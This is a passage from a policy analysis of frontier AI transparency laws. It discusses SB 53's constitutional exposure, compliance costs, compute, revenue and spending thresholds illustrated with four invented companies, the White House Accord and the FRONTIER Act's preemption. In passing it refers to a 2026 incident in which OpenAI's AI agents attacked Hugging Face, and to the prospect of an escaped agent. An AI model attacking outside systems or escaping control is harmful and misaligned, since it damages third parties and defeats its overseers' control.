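The trade-secret claim would be hard to repeat against SB 53, which doesn't cover training data and lets developers redact trade secrets. Bernal's order also suggests that a court would want the developer to identify the actual secret at risk, and would probably not accept a general warning about competitors.

### Compelled speech and predictions of risk

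The speech claim could reach further. On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California laws that require large companies to report on climate change. It allowed the state to make companies report their own emissions and the emissions from the energy they buy. But it found that the state probably violates the First Amendment by making them report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, or publish an assessment of their financial risks from climate change.

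The judges treated the figures for a company's own operations as factual commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), they saw the financial-risk assessments as predictive, value-laden judgements on a politically contested subject, made within a framework the state prescribed. They applied strict scrutiny to the requirement to disclose those assessments, and it failed.

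SB 53 also requires developers to report both facts and predictions. A developer could argue that the state can require developers to report the tests they ran, much as a factory reports last year's emissions, but not to give a judgement about the remaining risk of catastrophe.

California would have some good replies. SB 53 requires a developer to summarize assessments it carried out under its own framework, using thresholds it chose, and the report accompanies a product the developer offers to others. The climate-risk reports, by contrast, covered a company's whole business and future strategy. However, the state still requires the developer to have such a framework. No court has decided how these arguments apply to a frontier AI law.

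If a court did apply strict scrutiny to SB 53, the law's defenders would have to show that voluntary safety reporting was inadequate. In the climate case, the judges faulted California for not choosing less restrictive methods, such as encouraging voluntary disclosure. Defenders could point out that only five of the sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments had published safety evaluations by the end of 2024. A developer could answer that those five included most of the leading companies.

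California would also need evidence that the reports reduce harm. In the climate case, the state had offered no evidence linking reports on suppliers' emissions to lower emissions, and nobody has yet measured such an effect for AI safety reports. The judges suggested that the state could regulate emissions directly. The equivalent for AI would be rules on how companies build and release models, so a developer that defeated a reporting duty on these grounds might face a more demanding law instead.

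The climate decision is preliminary, and the judges were divided. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* notes that Judge Bennett, who dissented in part, would also have suspended the emissions reporting requirement, and that a larger panel or the Supreme Court could review the case. Even a successful challenge might not remove all of SB 53, because under the act the other provisions remain in force if a court strikes one down. The confidential filings might also be easier to defend than the public reports, because they don't require a company to speak to the public.

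### What compliance costs

No developer or government seems to have published a measured cost of complying with SB 53 or the corresponding rules in New York, Illinois and the EU, so claims that the cost is trivial or crippling are mostly guesses.

Any measurement of compliance costs would first have to separate the cost of a safety programme from the cost added by the law. Suppose a company spends $10 million on tests for biological risk and $300,000 on writing, legal review and redaction. The law costs it $300,000 if it would have run the tests anyway, but $10.3 million if it ran them only because of the law. The leading developers were testing their models long before 2026, so the law's cost to them is probably closer to the cost of the reporting alone.

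Belfield argues that documentation would cost a small fraction of what a company spends on a frontier training run, because the company already has the information. He gives no amount. He cites two analyses of the EU's AI Act in support, but one dates from September 2021, when the draft act did not yet address models of this kind. The comparison is also not very informative, since almost any office expense is small compared with a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. It leaves out the time of the specialists who run the tests, who may be hard to replace while they help lawyers describe the tests.

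Security could cost far more than paperwork. Belfield describes the highest of RAND's security levels as technically and organisationally difficult to reach, and as involving more staff vetting and tighter limits on access to hardware and software. But SB 53 doesn't require any particular level, so each company largely decides how much to spend.

Audits have no established price either. One of the few known figures is the roughly $400,000 in model credits that METR used to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. That was a single investigation of about 1,200 agents, and it is a poor guide to the cost of checking each year whether a company has followed its framework.

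The largest number in the debate comes from the trade group CCIA, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which estimates that the federal government would gain $600 billion from 2026 to 2035 if Congress displaced state AI laws. CFO Dive notes that the association lobbies for companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. The estimate has two parts:

- $39 billion from cheaper procurement, on the assumption that federal contractors would become more productive;
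- $561 billion in extra tax receipts, on the assumption that AI would raise productivity and so increase GDP.

About 94% of the total therefore depends on future economic growth. The estimate covers state AI regulation in general, and neither part of it is a saving on safety reports. CCIA counts 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, and at most two of them are frontier laws, those of California and New York. Even if the estimate is correct, it doesn't show what those two laws cost.

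The result is also sensitive to its assumptions. In another article for the association, its chief economist, Wagener, puts the benefit over a decade at up to $269 billion, with $65 billion from procurement and up to $204 billion from taxes. The tax figure in the larger estimate is nearly three times as high.

Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, cites another widely quoted figure, a projection that Colorado's 2024 AI act would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less in economic output. That act addresses algorithmic discrimination and would have applied to many businesses that use AI to make decisions about people, whereas SB 53 covers the few companies that train frontier models.

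These estimates don't include what outsiders spend to get information when companies don't have to report it. In a brief supporting AB 2013, the Center for Investigative Reporting described how one of its journalists spent more than a year going through contracts and tax filings to find out how pregnancy clinics in Florida operated, according to IBTimes UK's *'Strains Credulity'*. A simple disclosure form might have provided much of this information. A year of similar work might still not uncover the results of a test that a frontier AI company ran on its own computers.

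## Scaling reporting duties to the size of the company

Reporting costs of $1 million are 0.2% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 10% for one earning $10 million, so there is good reason to ask less of small companies. But the damage a model can do depends little on its developer's revenue, and a start-up with no paying customers could train a dangerous model. The California Legislature acknowledged in the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that smaller companies' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risks, and that the state might then need another law.

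A cut-off should therefore exempt companies that can't afford the paperwork and cover those whose models are dangerous, but no single number does both well.

### What to measure

Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to choose a measure that fits the law's purpose, such as a limit on revenue or staff to protect start-ups, or test results to prevent the misuse of particular abilities. They also ask how early a developer can know whether the law covers it, how hard the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it.

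| Measure | Example | When the developer knows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^26 operations in the US states, 10^25 in the EU | Roughly, before training starts | Efficient models; computing used while the model answers |
| Revenue | $500 million in the US states | When the year ends | Laboratories that live on investors' money |
| Spending on AI research | About $1 billion a year in Anthropic's 2025 proposal | During the year | Cheap models that build on expensive ones |
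| Number of users | 10,000 registered business users, one factor among several in the EU | After release | Internal use; downloaded copies; one malicious user |
| Tested capability | Thresholds in companies' own frameworks | After training | Abilities that the tests fail to reveal |

Training compute became the usual measure because developers budget for it before they start, and data centre operators can confirm roughly how much they used. It is less useful as a measure of danger. If engineers halved the computing needed for a given level of ability every year, a model as capable as one that took 10^26 operations would need only 1.25 × 10^25 three years later, far below the American threshold and just above the European one. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer before it replies, which does not add to the training total.

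Developers can also stay under the threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models whose computing cost at least $5 million. According to CSIS, legislators were probably thinking of DeepSeek, whose R1 model reportedly cost only $6 million, although the experiments behind it seem to have cost far more. New York later dropped the rule, which would have missed small but powerful models made in other ways.

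Michigan's pending bill, HB 4668, is also meant to count the cost of experiments. It would cover a developer that spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on computing for all its models over the previous 12 months. It would therefore cover a company that built a cheap model after an expensive research programme, but not one that built a cheap model using research someone else paid for.

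Bommasani and colleagues caution against borrowing measures of company size, such as headcount, from other industries, because some of the most important AI developers are small by those standards. Such measures would also cover huge companies that are only experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids this second problem by counting revenue only for companies that have already crossed its computing threshold.

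Basing reporting duties on user numbers suits harms that grow with use. The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, puts heavier duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. But a single user could be enough for a biological attack, and OpenAI had not released the main model involved in July's attack on Hugging Face.

Tested capability comes closest to what legislators care about, but developers learn the results late. A rule on how to handle training data, for example, can't sensibly depend on a test the developer runs after training. Developers would also run the tests that determine whether the law covers them.

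Self-assessment has already failed in New York City, where employers judge for themselves whether a law on automated hiring tools applies to them. In a 2024 study cited by Bommasani and colleagues, Lucas Wright and co-authors found that only 18 of 391 employers had posted the audits the law requires. Nobody could tell how many of the rest were breaking the law and how many had decided, perhaps correctly, that it didn't apply to them. SB 53 is open to the same problem because companies don't have to publish how much computing power they used.

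### The two tiers in California

SB 53 imposes duties only on companies that exceed a computing threshold, and it imposes more duties on those that also exceed a revenue threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes this combination as a way to cover the largest developers and the riskiest models without burdening smaller companies.

| Duty | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
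|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Basic facts about the model | Summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| Safety framework | – | Publish it, follow it and review it every year |
| Internal use | – | Confidential risk summaries to the state |
| Incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | – |
| Honesty | No misleading statements about catastrophic risk | No misleading statements about following the framework |
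| Employees | No retaliation against safety staff; notice of their rights | An anonymous internal reporting channel |
| Civil penalty | – | Up to $1 million per violation |

Developers in the lower tier don't risk SB 53's civil penalties, but safety staff who suffer retaliation can sue them for an injunction and recover attorney's fees, whatever the company's revenue. The Attorney General might also argue that a small developer that ignores SB 53 is engaging in an unlawful business practice under the older Unfair Competition Law, though no court has ruled on that argument.

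The revenue test includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning any company that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that has the same parent. A large technology company therefore can't avoid the upper tier by training its models in a subsidiary with no sales. It is less clear whether an investor that owns, say, 40% of a laboratory counts as an affiliate, because the act doesn't define control.

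Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a developer that earned $50 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not enter the upper tier until 1 January 2028. By then it could have been selling its model for a year without publishing a framework.

The act expressly combines affiliates' revenue but not their computing. A company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing to cross the threshold. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and its sister company improves it with another 4 × 10^25. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 makes it a frontier model, but on a literal reading it has no frontier developer. A court might well reject that reading, since the legislature asked for the act to be "liberally construed".

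The same wording probably exempts a company that makes modest changes to someone else's model. The adapted model is still a frontier model, because the computing used in its original training counts towards its total, but the company that adapted it used little computing of its own. If that company removed the safeguards, it would owe no transparency report, and neither would the original developer, because it isn't deploying the altered version. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered some of these cases, as it included models that cost at least $10 million to fine-tune.

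### Smaller developers in Europe, and Anthropic's spending test

The EU's duties start at a much lower compute threshold. Providers must produce basic documentation and a copyright policy for general-purpose models trained with at least 10^23 operations, and the systemic-risk duties normally begin at 10^25. Small companies above the higher threshold are not exempt from those duties, but the AI Act calls for simpler ways for smaller companies to comply, and the Code of Practice allows the AI Office to excuse them from some reporting commitments.

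The EU's standard definition of a small or medium-sized company fits AI laboratories badly. It covers companies with fewer than 250 employees and either no more than €50 million in annual turnover or no more than €43 million in assets. An independent laboratory with 200 employees, low sales and billions of euros' worth of chips can therefore qualify.

Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of the modified version if its changes use more than a third of the computing that went into the original. This threshold gives companies more certainty than SB 53's wording does, but removing a model's safeguards can take far less computing than that.

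Unlike SB 53, Anthropic's 2025 transparency proposal includes a spending test that could identify well-funded laboratories. It suggests exempting smaller developers using a threshold of around $100 million in annual revenue, or around $1 billion in annual research and development or capital spending. It would combine such thresholds with measures of the model itself, such as training compute and test results, and review them as the technology changes.

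### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the main trigger for frontier AI rules should be a feature of the company, such as its total spending on AI research and development, rather than the computing power used to train any one model.

One argument for tying reporting duties to a company's spending is that a model-based trigger goes out of date quickly. Developers now get much of their progress from methods that a count of training operations measures poorly, so legislators would have to keep revising the threshold. A company that spends billions of dollars on AI research is very likely to be near the frontier, whichever methods it uses.

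They also argue that many risks come from what a company does rather than from the properties of one finished model. Weak security could let thieves take every model a company owns, and researchers may use an unreleased system for months before the company decides whether to sell it. OpenAI's 2026 incidents fit this argument well. They involved several models, some unreleased, and the common factor was how the company tested and monitored its agents.

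Financial regulators already scale oversight to a company's size. The Federal Reserve supervises American banks with at least $250 billion in assets more closely as whole institutions, so officials don't have to decide which individual loan is dangerous. Basing reporting duties on AI spending would also exempt nearly all start-ups.

The obvious difficulty is a small company that copies an expensive model cheaply. Bommasani and colleagues cite DeepSeek when they warn that small entities can build influential and potentially risky models. But they are objecting to generic measures of company size, partly because those measures ignore how the AI industry works. Spending on AI research fits the industry much better, so their position is closer to supporting that measure than it first appears.

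Spending is also hard to measure. A company that rents chips and one that buys them will report very different figures in the same year, and engineers at a search company may work on both AI models and advertising. Regulators would need a standard definition of AI research spending, and many laboratories are private and publish no accounts.

SB 53 is already partly company-based. Whether a developer is covered depends on its models, but a large developer's framework must cover its security, governance and internal use of models. Replacing the model-based test would therefore change which developers are covered more than it would change their duties.

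### Four invented companies

Consider four companies that offer their models in California, New York, Illinois and the EU:

- Alder earns $20 billion a year and spends $10 billion on AI research. It trained its model with 5 × 10^26 operations and lets anyone download the weights.
- Birch has 200 employees, earns $40 million and spends $3 billion of its investors' money on AI research. It trained its model with 3 × 10^26 operations.
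- Cedar earns $8 billion, mostly from ordinary business software, and spends $800 million on AI research. It trained its model with 4 × 10^25 operations.
- Dogwood earns $10 million. It downloads Alder's model, fine-tunes it with 10^23 operations and removes some of its safeguards.

The next table assumes that the state laws are fully in force, that most research spending goes to computing, and that a company-based law would apply to companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI research.

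| Scheme | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Dogwood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Every duty, with registration in New York and Illinois and an audit in Illinois | Basic report and incident reports | Nothing | Nothing |
| EU | Every systemic-risk duty | Every systemic-risk duty, perhaps with simpler reporting | Every systemic-risk duty | No systemic-risk duties |
| Anthropic's 2025 proposal | Published framework and model reports | Same as Alder | Depends on the computing and capability lines, which the proposal leaves open | Nothing |
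| Michigan's bill | Published framework and audits | Same as Alder | Same as Alder | Nothing |
| Company-based law | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Birch's case is the strongest argument against relying on revenue. Its training run was 60% as large as Alder's, but the three states would get little more from it than a page of basic facts. Birch doesn't need protection from the cost of reporting, because a $1 million compliance bill would be 2.5% of its revenue but only 0.03% of its research budget. In Europe, by contrast, the maximum fine for Birch would be €15 million, because that is more than 3% of its turnover. A fine of that size would be over a third of its annual revenue.

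If Alder bought a controlling stake in Birch, Birch would immediately become a large frontier developer, because Alder's revenue for the previous year would count. If Alder instead bought a small stake and signed a contract to use all of Birch's models, Birch would probably stay in the lower tier.

Cedar's training compute is between the European and American thresholds. Cedar has no duties under the state laws today, but it would be wise to keep a running total because later training of the same model also counts. If it adds 7 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the total will reach 1.1 × 10^26, and its software revenue will put it directly in the upper tier.

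No scheme in the table puts heavy duties on Dogwood, and a threshold low enough to cover it would also cover thousands of harmless businesses that adapt models for customer service or translation. Alder is better placed to deal with the danger. Before releasing the weights, it can test how easily someone could remove the safeguards and what the model could then do, and summarize the results in its transparency report. This would also address much of the CalChamber coalition's worry about open models, because Alder would report a foreseeable risk without becoming responsible for everything Dogwood does later.

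### Companies that stay small on purpose

Size exemptions can change how companies behave, and the best evidence comes from securities law. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, requires listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting and pay an outside auditor to check them. The Securities and Exchange Commission repeatedly postponed these rules for companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors) below $75 million, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from the auditor's check.

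Feng Gao, Joanna Wu and Jerold Zimmerman studied the early years of this exemption in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (2009) and found signs that some companies were trying to stay below the $75 million line. Compared with similar companies that had less reason to care about the line, these companies invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. They also released more bad news and reported lower earnings, both of which can hold down a share price.

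In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2024), Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu found an excess of companies just below several size thresholds that regulators introduced between 1992 and 2012. If companies didn't mind crossing a threshold, there should be about as many just below it as just above. A company that gives up growth to avoid a rule must expect the rule to cost it more than the growth is worth, so the researchers used the size of this excess, known as bunching, to estimate how expensive companies think the rules are. For the median listed American company, they estimated the total cost of the disclosure and governance rules at 4.1% of its market value.

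That is a substantial cost, but the same study found that rising regulatory costs explained only a small part of the fall in the number of listed American companies. The 4.1% figure also covers a large body of financial regulation, so it can't be used to estimate the cost of an AI safety report.

AI developers would have less reason to hold down their revenue. Suppose that entering California's upper tier costs $3 million a year, and that a developer makes 50 cents of profit on each extra dollar of revenue. A developer that would otherwise have $506 million in revenue would lose $3 million of profit by staying at $500 million, the same amount it would save by avoiding the upper tier. Holding back would therefore be profitable only for developers whose revenue would otherwise fall between $500 million and $506 million. Few are likely to finish a year in that range, especially when their sales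 are growing quickly.

The computing threshold is easier to stay under. A developer could stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, 1% below the American threshold, and lose almost nothing in performance. The leading laboratories are unlikely to do this because they use much larger training runs to compete, but a company a little behind them might. Regulators could look for training runs clustered just below 10^26, but only if developers had to disclose their computing totals.

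### More models above the line

CSIS, citing estimates from the research group Epoch AI, counted only three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concluded that in practice the main duties in California and New York would apply only to xAI and OpenAI.

The true number was probably higher, because developers often keep their training compute secret and outsiders can estimate it only for some models. The count includes no Anthropic models, although Anthropic is among the large developers due to register in New York. Even if the count is right, a legal threshold that outside experts can't apply with confidence is a problem.

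Mondaq reports a projection of about 30 models trained with more than 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, without naming the analysts who made it. The number would nearly double every year. The number of companies would grow more slowly, because one developer may release several large models, but each new model would need its own transparency report.

As computing gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold will cover ordinary models that are far behind the best. It will also miss models that are as dangerous as those legislators meant to cover, because more efficient training will let developers build them with less compute. Raising the threshold to 10^27 operations would reduce the first problem but make the second worse.

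A relative threshold would follow the frontier automatically, for instance by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power used in the largest known training run. The number of covered models might then stay fairly stable. But if a model could help someone build a weapon in 2026, a similar one could still do so in 2029, when it may be far behind the frontier. Developers would also need to know the size of their competitors' largest training run, which competitors may not want to disclose.

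The EU can respond faster than California. The Commission can change the computing threshold through secondary legislation, and it can designate a smaller model based on factors such as its test results, data and number of business users. A scientific panel can also alert the AI Office to a model that falls below the threshold but may need to be covered.

In California, only the legislature can change the definitions. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology, in its yearly recommendations, to prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that let a company know early whether it is covered. Under the law, the definitions it recommends for "large frontier developer" should also capture well-resourced companies. That gives the department a good reason to propose a spending test, since Birch is plainly well resourced. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by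 staying narrow* argues that SB 53's value will depend partly on the state keeping its definition of the frontier up to date.

The size lines will matter more if the duties become heavier. In November 2026, an expert panel convened by Governor Newsom recommended independent testing of models and incident reports within 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The recommendations CalMatters lists would not move the revenue or computing line. If legislators added testing only to the upper tier, the gap between Alder's duties and Birch's would grow.

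### Phasing duties in

A law could add duties gradually instead of in one large jump at $500 million. In the earlier example, if the $3 million in annual costs arrived in three steps of $1 million each, a company would never give up more than $1 million of profit to avoid the next step. Assuming developers are spread evenly across the relevant revenue levels, the total profit they sacrificed to stay small would fall by two-thirds.

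For frontier AI, that saving would be modest, since few companies are close to the revenue line. Phasing is more useful for reaching companies such as Birch and Cedar earlier, with duties that suit the risk. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that if legislators use training compute at all, it may work best as a cheap first filter for finding developers that deserve a closer look. A law could build on that idea in three stages:

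1. Developers above 10^25 operations run a short set of common safety tests, send the results to the state and report serious incidents.
2. Developers above 10^26, and those below it with worrying test results, also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments.
3. Developers in the second stage that have more than $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending also file internal-use summaries and pay for an annual audit.

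Alder and Birch would reach the third stage. Cedar would stay in the first unless its tests raised concerns, in which case it would move straight to the third because of its revenue. Dogwood would still have no duties, so the law would also need to require Alder to test its model before releasing the weights.

Incident reports belong in the first stage because they place almost no burden on a company until something goes wrong. The state could also ask for more detail after a serious incident than after a minor one. California already encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the computing threshold.

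The main weakness of this scheme is that it needs common tests, and developers and governments haven't yet agreed on any. Until they do, the second stage would depend on companies' own judgement of their results. Having three stages also means more thresholds to measure and more room for argument about which stage a company belongs in, and a small developer may need to pay a lawyer to find out.

Duties can also be phased in over time. Illinois, for example, will give new large developers 90 days to start hiring an auditor. Securities law allows longer: under the JOBS Act of 2012, a newly listed company with annual revenue below about $1.2 billion can go without the auditor's check of its financial controls for up to five years. That is reasonable for financial controls, which a company can improve as it grows, but it would be far too long for frontier AI, where a developer can go from its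 first large training run to a widely used model in months. A 90-day grace period for the paperwork, with incident reporting from the first day, would give a new company time to hire people while keeping the state informed.

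## The federal choice in the United States

No federal law yet requires frontier developers to report on their safety work. The Trump administration prefers a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would impose reporting duties and audits on those six companies and others. It would also preempt, or displace, some state law, and much of the argument in Washington has been about that provision.

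### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Accord. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of its single page, which commits each company to four layers of control:

1. internal controls that track a model's abilities and behaviour from training through to deployment, watch for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep the model out of systems it isn't meant to enter;
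2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether someone fixes the problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same things;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

None of the four layers includes a promise to publish anything or to report incidents to the government. The 2023 White House commitments did include a promise to publish reports on significant new models.

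The Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force because it sets no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise the companies, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains. It also leaves open who the auditors will be and what they must test. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that companies can "define what counts as safety", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). A signatory that falsely claimed to have passed an audit might still be sued under consumer-protection law. OpenAI faces a similar lawsuit in California over its assurances about testing.

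The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, who have 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December and set the first dates for carrying out the Accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. By 31 January it is to have minimum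 standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have held its board committee's first meeting.

The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. But if they keep to these dates, they will have outside auditors a year before audits become mandatory in Illinois, the only state to require them. That would be a point in favour of voluntary action, though the public will learn what the auditors find only if the companies choose to publish it.

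Under another voluntary scheme, which Trump ordered in June, federal agencies review new frontier models before release. In September a group of organizations asked the White House to publish the framework for those reviews. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that Congress needed to see the framework while writing its own rules.

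### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developers, each of which also has the duties of the tiers below it:

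| Tier | Who is in it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public transparency report with each new model, including risk assessments; incident reports |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development | A published safety framework; a yearly compliance audit; registration; reports on catastrophic risk, including from internal use |
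| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development | Ongoing assessment by a federally licensed verification organization |

The spending test would cover well-funded laboratories that the state laws treat as small. According to the summary, the bill counts the amounts over the previous 36 months and includes affiliates. Birch, the hypothetical company with $40 million in annual revenue and $3 billion in research spending, would exceed the $50 million revenue threshold in its second year if the bill adds the years together.

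A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days. A framework as undemanding as California's law seems to allow would then no longer be enough to comply. The Under Secretary could also raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending. The summary includes no power to lower them, so Congress would have to act if more efficient training made smaller models dangerous.

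The bill's list of critical safety incidents looks like California's, but the summary doesn't limit loss of control or theft of model weights to cases where someone is hurt. If the statutory definition is equally broad, OpenAI would have had to report July's attack.

The bill provides for two kinds of outside check. Auditors would check whether large developers had complied, much as Illinois's auditors will. Verification organizations would judge whether a very large developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. The second question is closer to what the public wants to know, but much harder to answer. An assessor would have to weigh, for example, faster drug research against a small and uncertain chance of mass death, and two competent assessors could easily disagree.

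A verification organization that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, for 45 days under a provisional order and 90 days under a final one. Renewing a final order would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

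Violating the reporting or audit rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day. A company that was 30 days late with a framework could owe up to $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California if a court counted the delay as one violation. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and enforce the federal rules.

| | White House Accord | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
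|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | The six companies that signed | Every developer above 10^26 operations, with more duties in two higher tiers |
| **Reader** | Each company's board committee | The public for frameworks, transparency reports and redacted audits; the Under Secretary for incidents and internal risks; state attorneys general who opt in |
| **Verification** | An outside auditor, with no set standard | A yearly compliance audit for large developers; a licensed assessor of risk as well for very large ones |
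| **Sanction** | None | Up to $1 million per violation per day; up to $10 million a day for breaking an emergency order, and criminal liability if the violation is willful |

According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026), assessment reports submitted to the Under Secretary would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests under the bill. But the Under Secretary could read them unredacted, whereas the Accord gives no official a right to read anything.

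### From a freeze on state laws to a federal floor

Opponents of state AI laws first tried to stop them without putting federal rules in their place. A budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws and barred states with "onerous" ones from certain federal broadband funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Commerce Department was to list such laws, according to Lennett's *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration still needed the courts or Congress to override these laws.

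In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan proposed combining federal duties with preemption in a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. The draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that this would displace California's training-data law, AB 2013, as well as the three frontier laws. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought the preemption would make it do more harm than good as written.

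The July bill narrowed the preemption. Its Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. AB 2013 would probably survive, because it isn't about catastrophic risk, and so would state protections for whistleblowers. The bill also expressly preserves laws that protect minors and rules on how people use AI.

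A state might argue that its law was already in force and so imposed nothing "new" under the clause. But in July the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. The office's summary gave no end date for the preemption.

On 19 November Trahan released a revised summary that replaces this clause with floor preemption, according to Broadband Breakfast. Federal law would set a minimum, and states could keep or pass stricter rules. If Congress gave companies five days to report an incident, for example, that limit would override California's 15-day deadline but leave the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois in force. The July version would probably have overridden all three.

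Two laws can be harder to compare for strictness than two deadlines, because each law may cover companies that the other does not. A frontier developer with $600 million in annual revenue and $800 million in AI spending over three years would need an audit in Illinois but not under the July bill, while Birch would need one under the bill but not in Illinois. If courts compared the laws as a whole, they might strike down the Illinois audit requirement because the federal one covers more dangerous companies. If they compared the laws company by company, both requirements could apply. Trahan's revision will have to settle this, but she has not released the full text.

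### The case for one rulebook

Matt Schruers, president of the trade group CCIA, says the industry wants a consistent standard that companies can follow in all 50 states. At a panel on 1 December, he argued that different definitions of AI products create uncertainty and that the cost of inconsistent rules falls hardest on smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the June draft, warned that a patchwork of 50 state laws could make America fall behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. OpenAI also wants national rules. CCIA estimates that the federal budget would gain $600 billion from preemption.

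For frontier developers, the patchwork so far consists of three laws with largely the same text. They differ in these respects:

| Subject | Difference | Simplest way to satisfy all three |
|---|---|---|
| Incident deadline | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois | Report within 72 hours everywhere |
| Where incident reports go | A different office in each state | Three filings, with much the same text |
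| Safety framework | New York wants each subject "in detail" | Write one framework to New York's standard |
| Risk summaries | Illinois wants them machine-readable | Publish one machine-readable version |
| Internal-use summaries | New York's are due within 30 days of the quarter's end | Use New York's calendar and file three times |
| Registration | Every two years or sooner in New York, yearly in Illinois, none in California | Two separate filings |
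| Independent audit | Only Illinois, from 2028 | One audit a year |

No requirement in the table forces a company to break one state's law to obey another's. The extra burden consists of duplicate filings and the Illinois audit, which a company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford. Smaller businesses, whose costs worry Schruers, mostly fall outside these laws.

His best example of a direct conflict comes from online child safety. Some laws require websites to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information websites would need to do so. But the FRONTIER Act preserves state laws protecting minors, so it would leave that conflict in place.

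The argument is stronger as a warning about the future. New York's office can make its own rules, and Michigan's pending bill sets different spending thresholds. If ten states each required a report within 72 hours, a company might have to fill in ten forms while its engineers were still trying to contain an escaped agent. A single federal office to receive incident reports would help. Congress could create one without preempting state laws, because those laws already accept compliance with suitable federal rules.

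### The states' reply and Utah's bill

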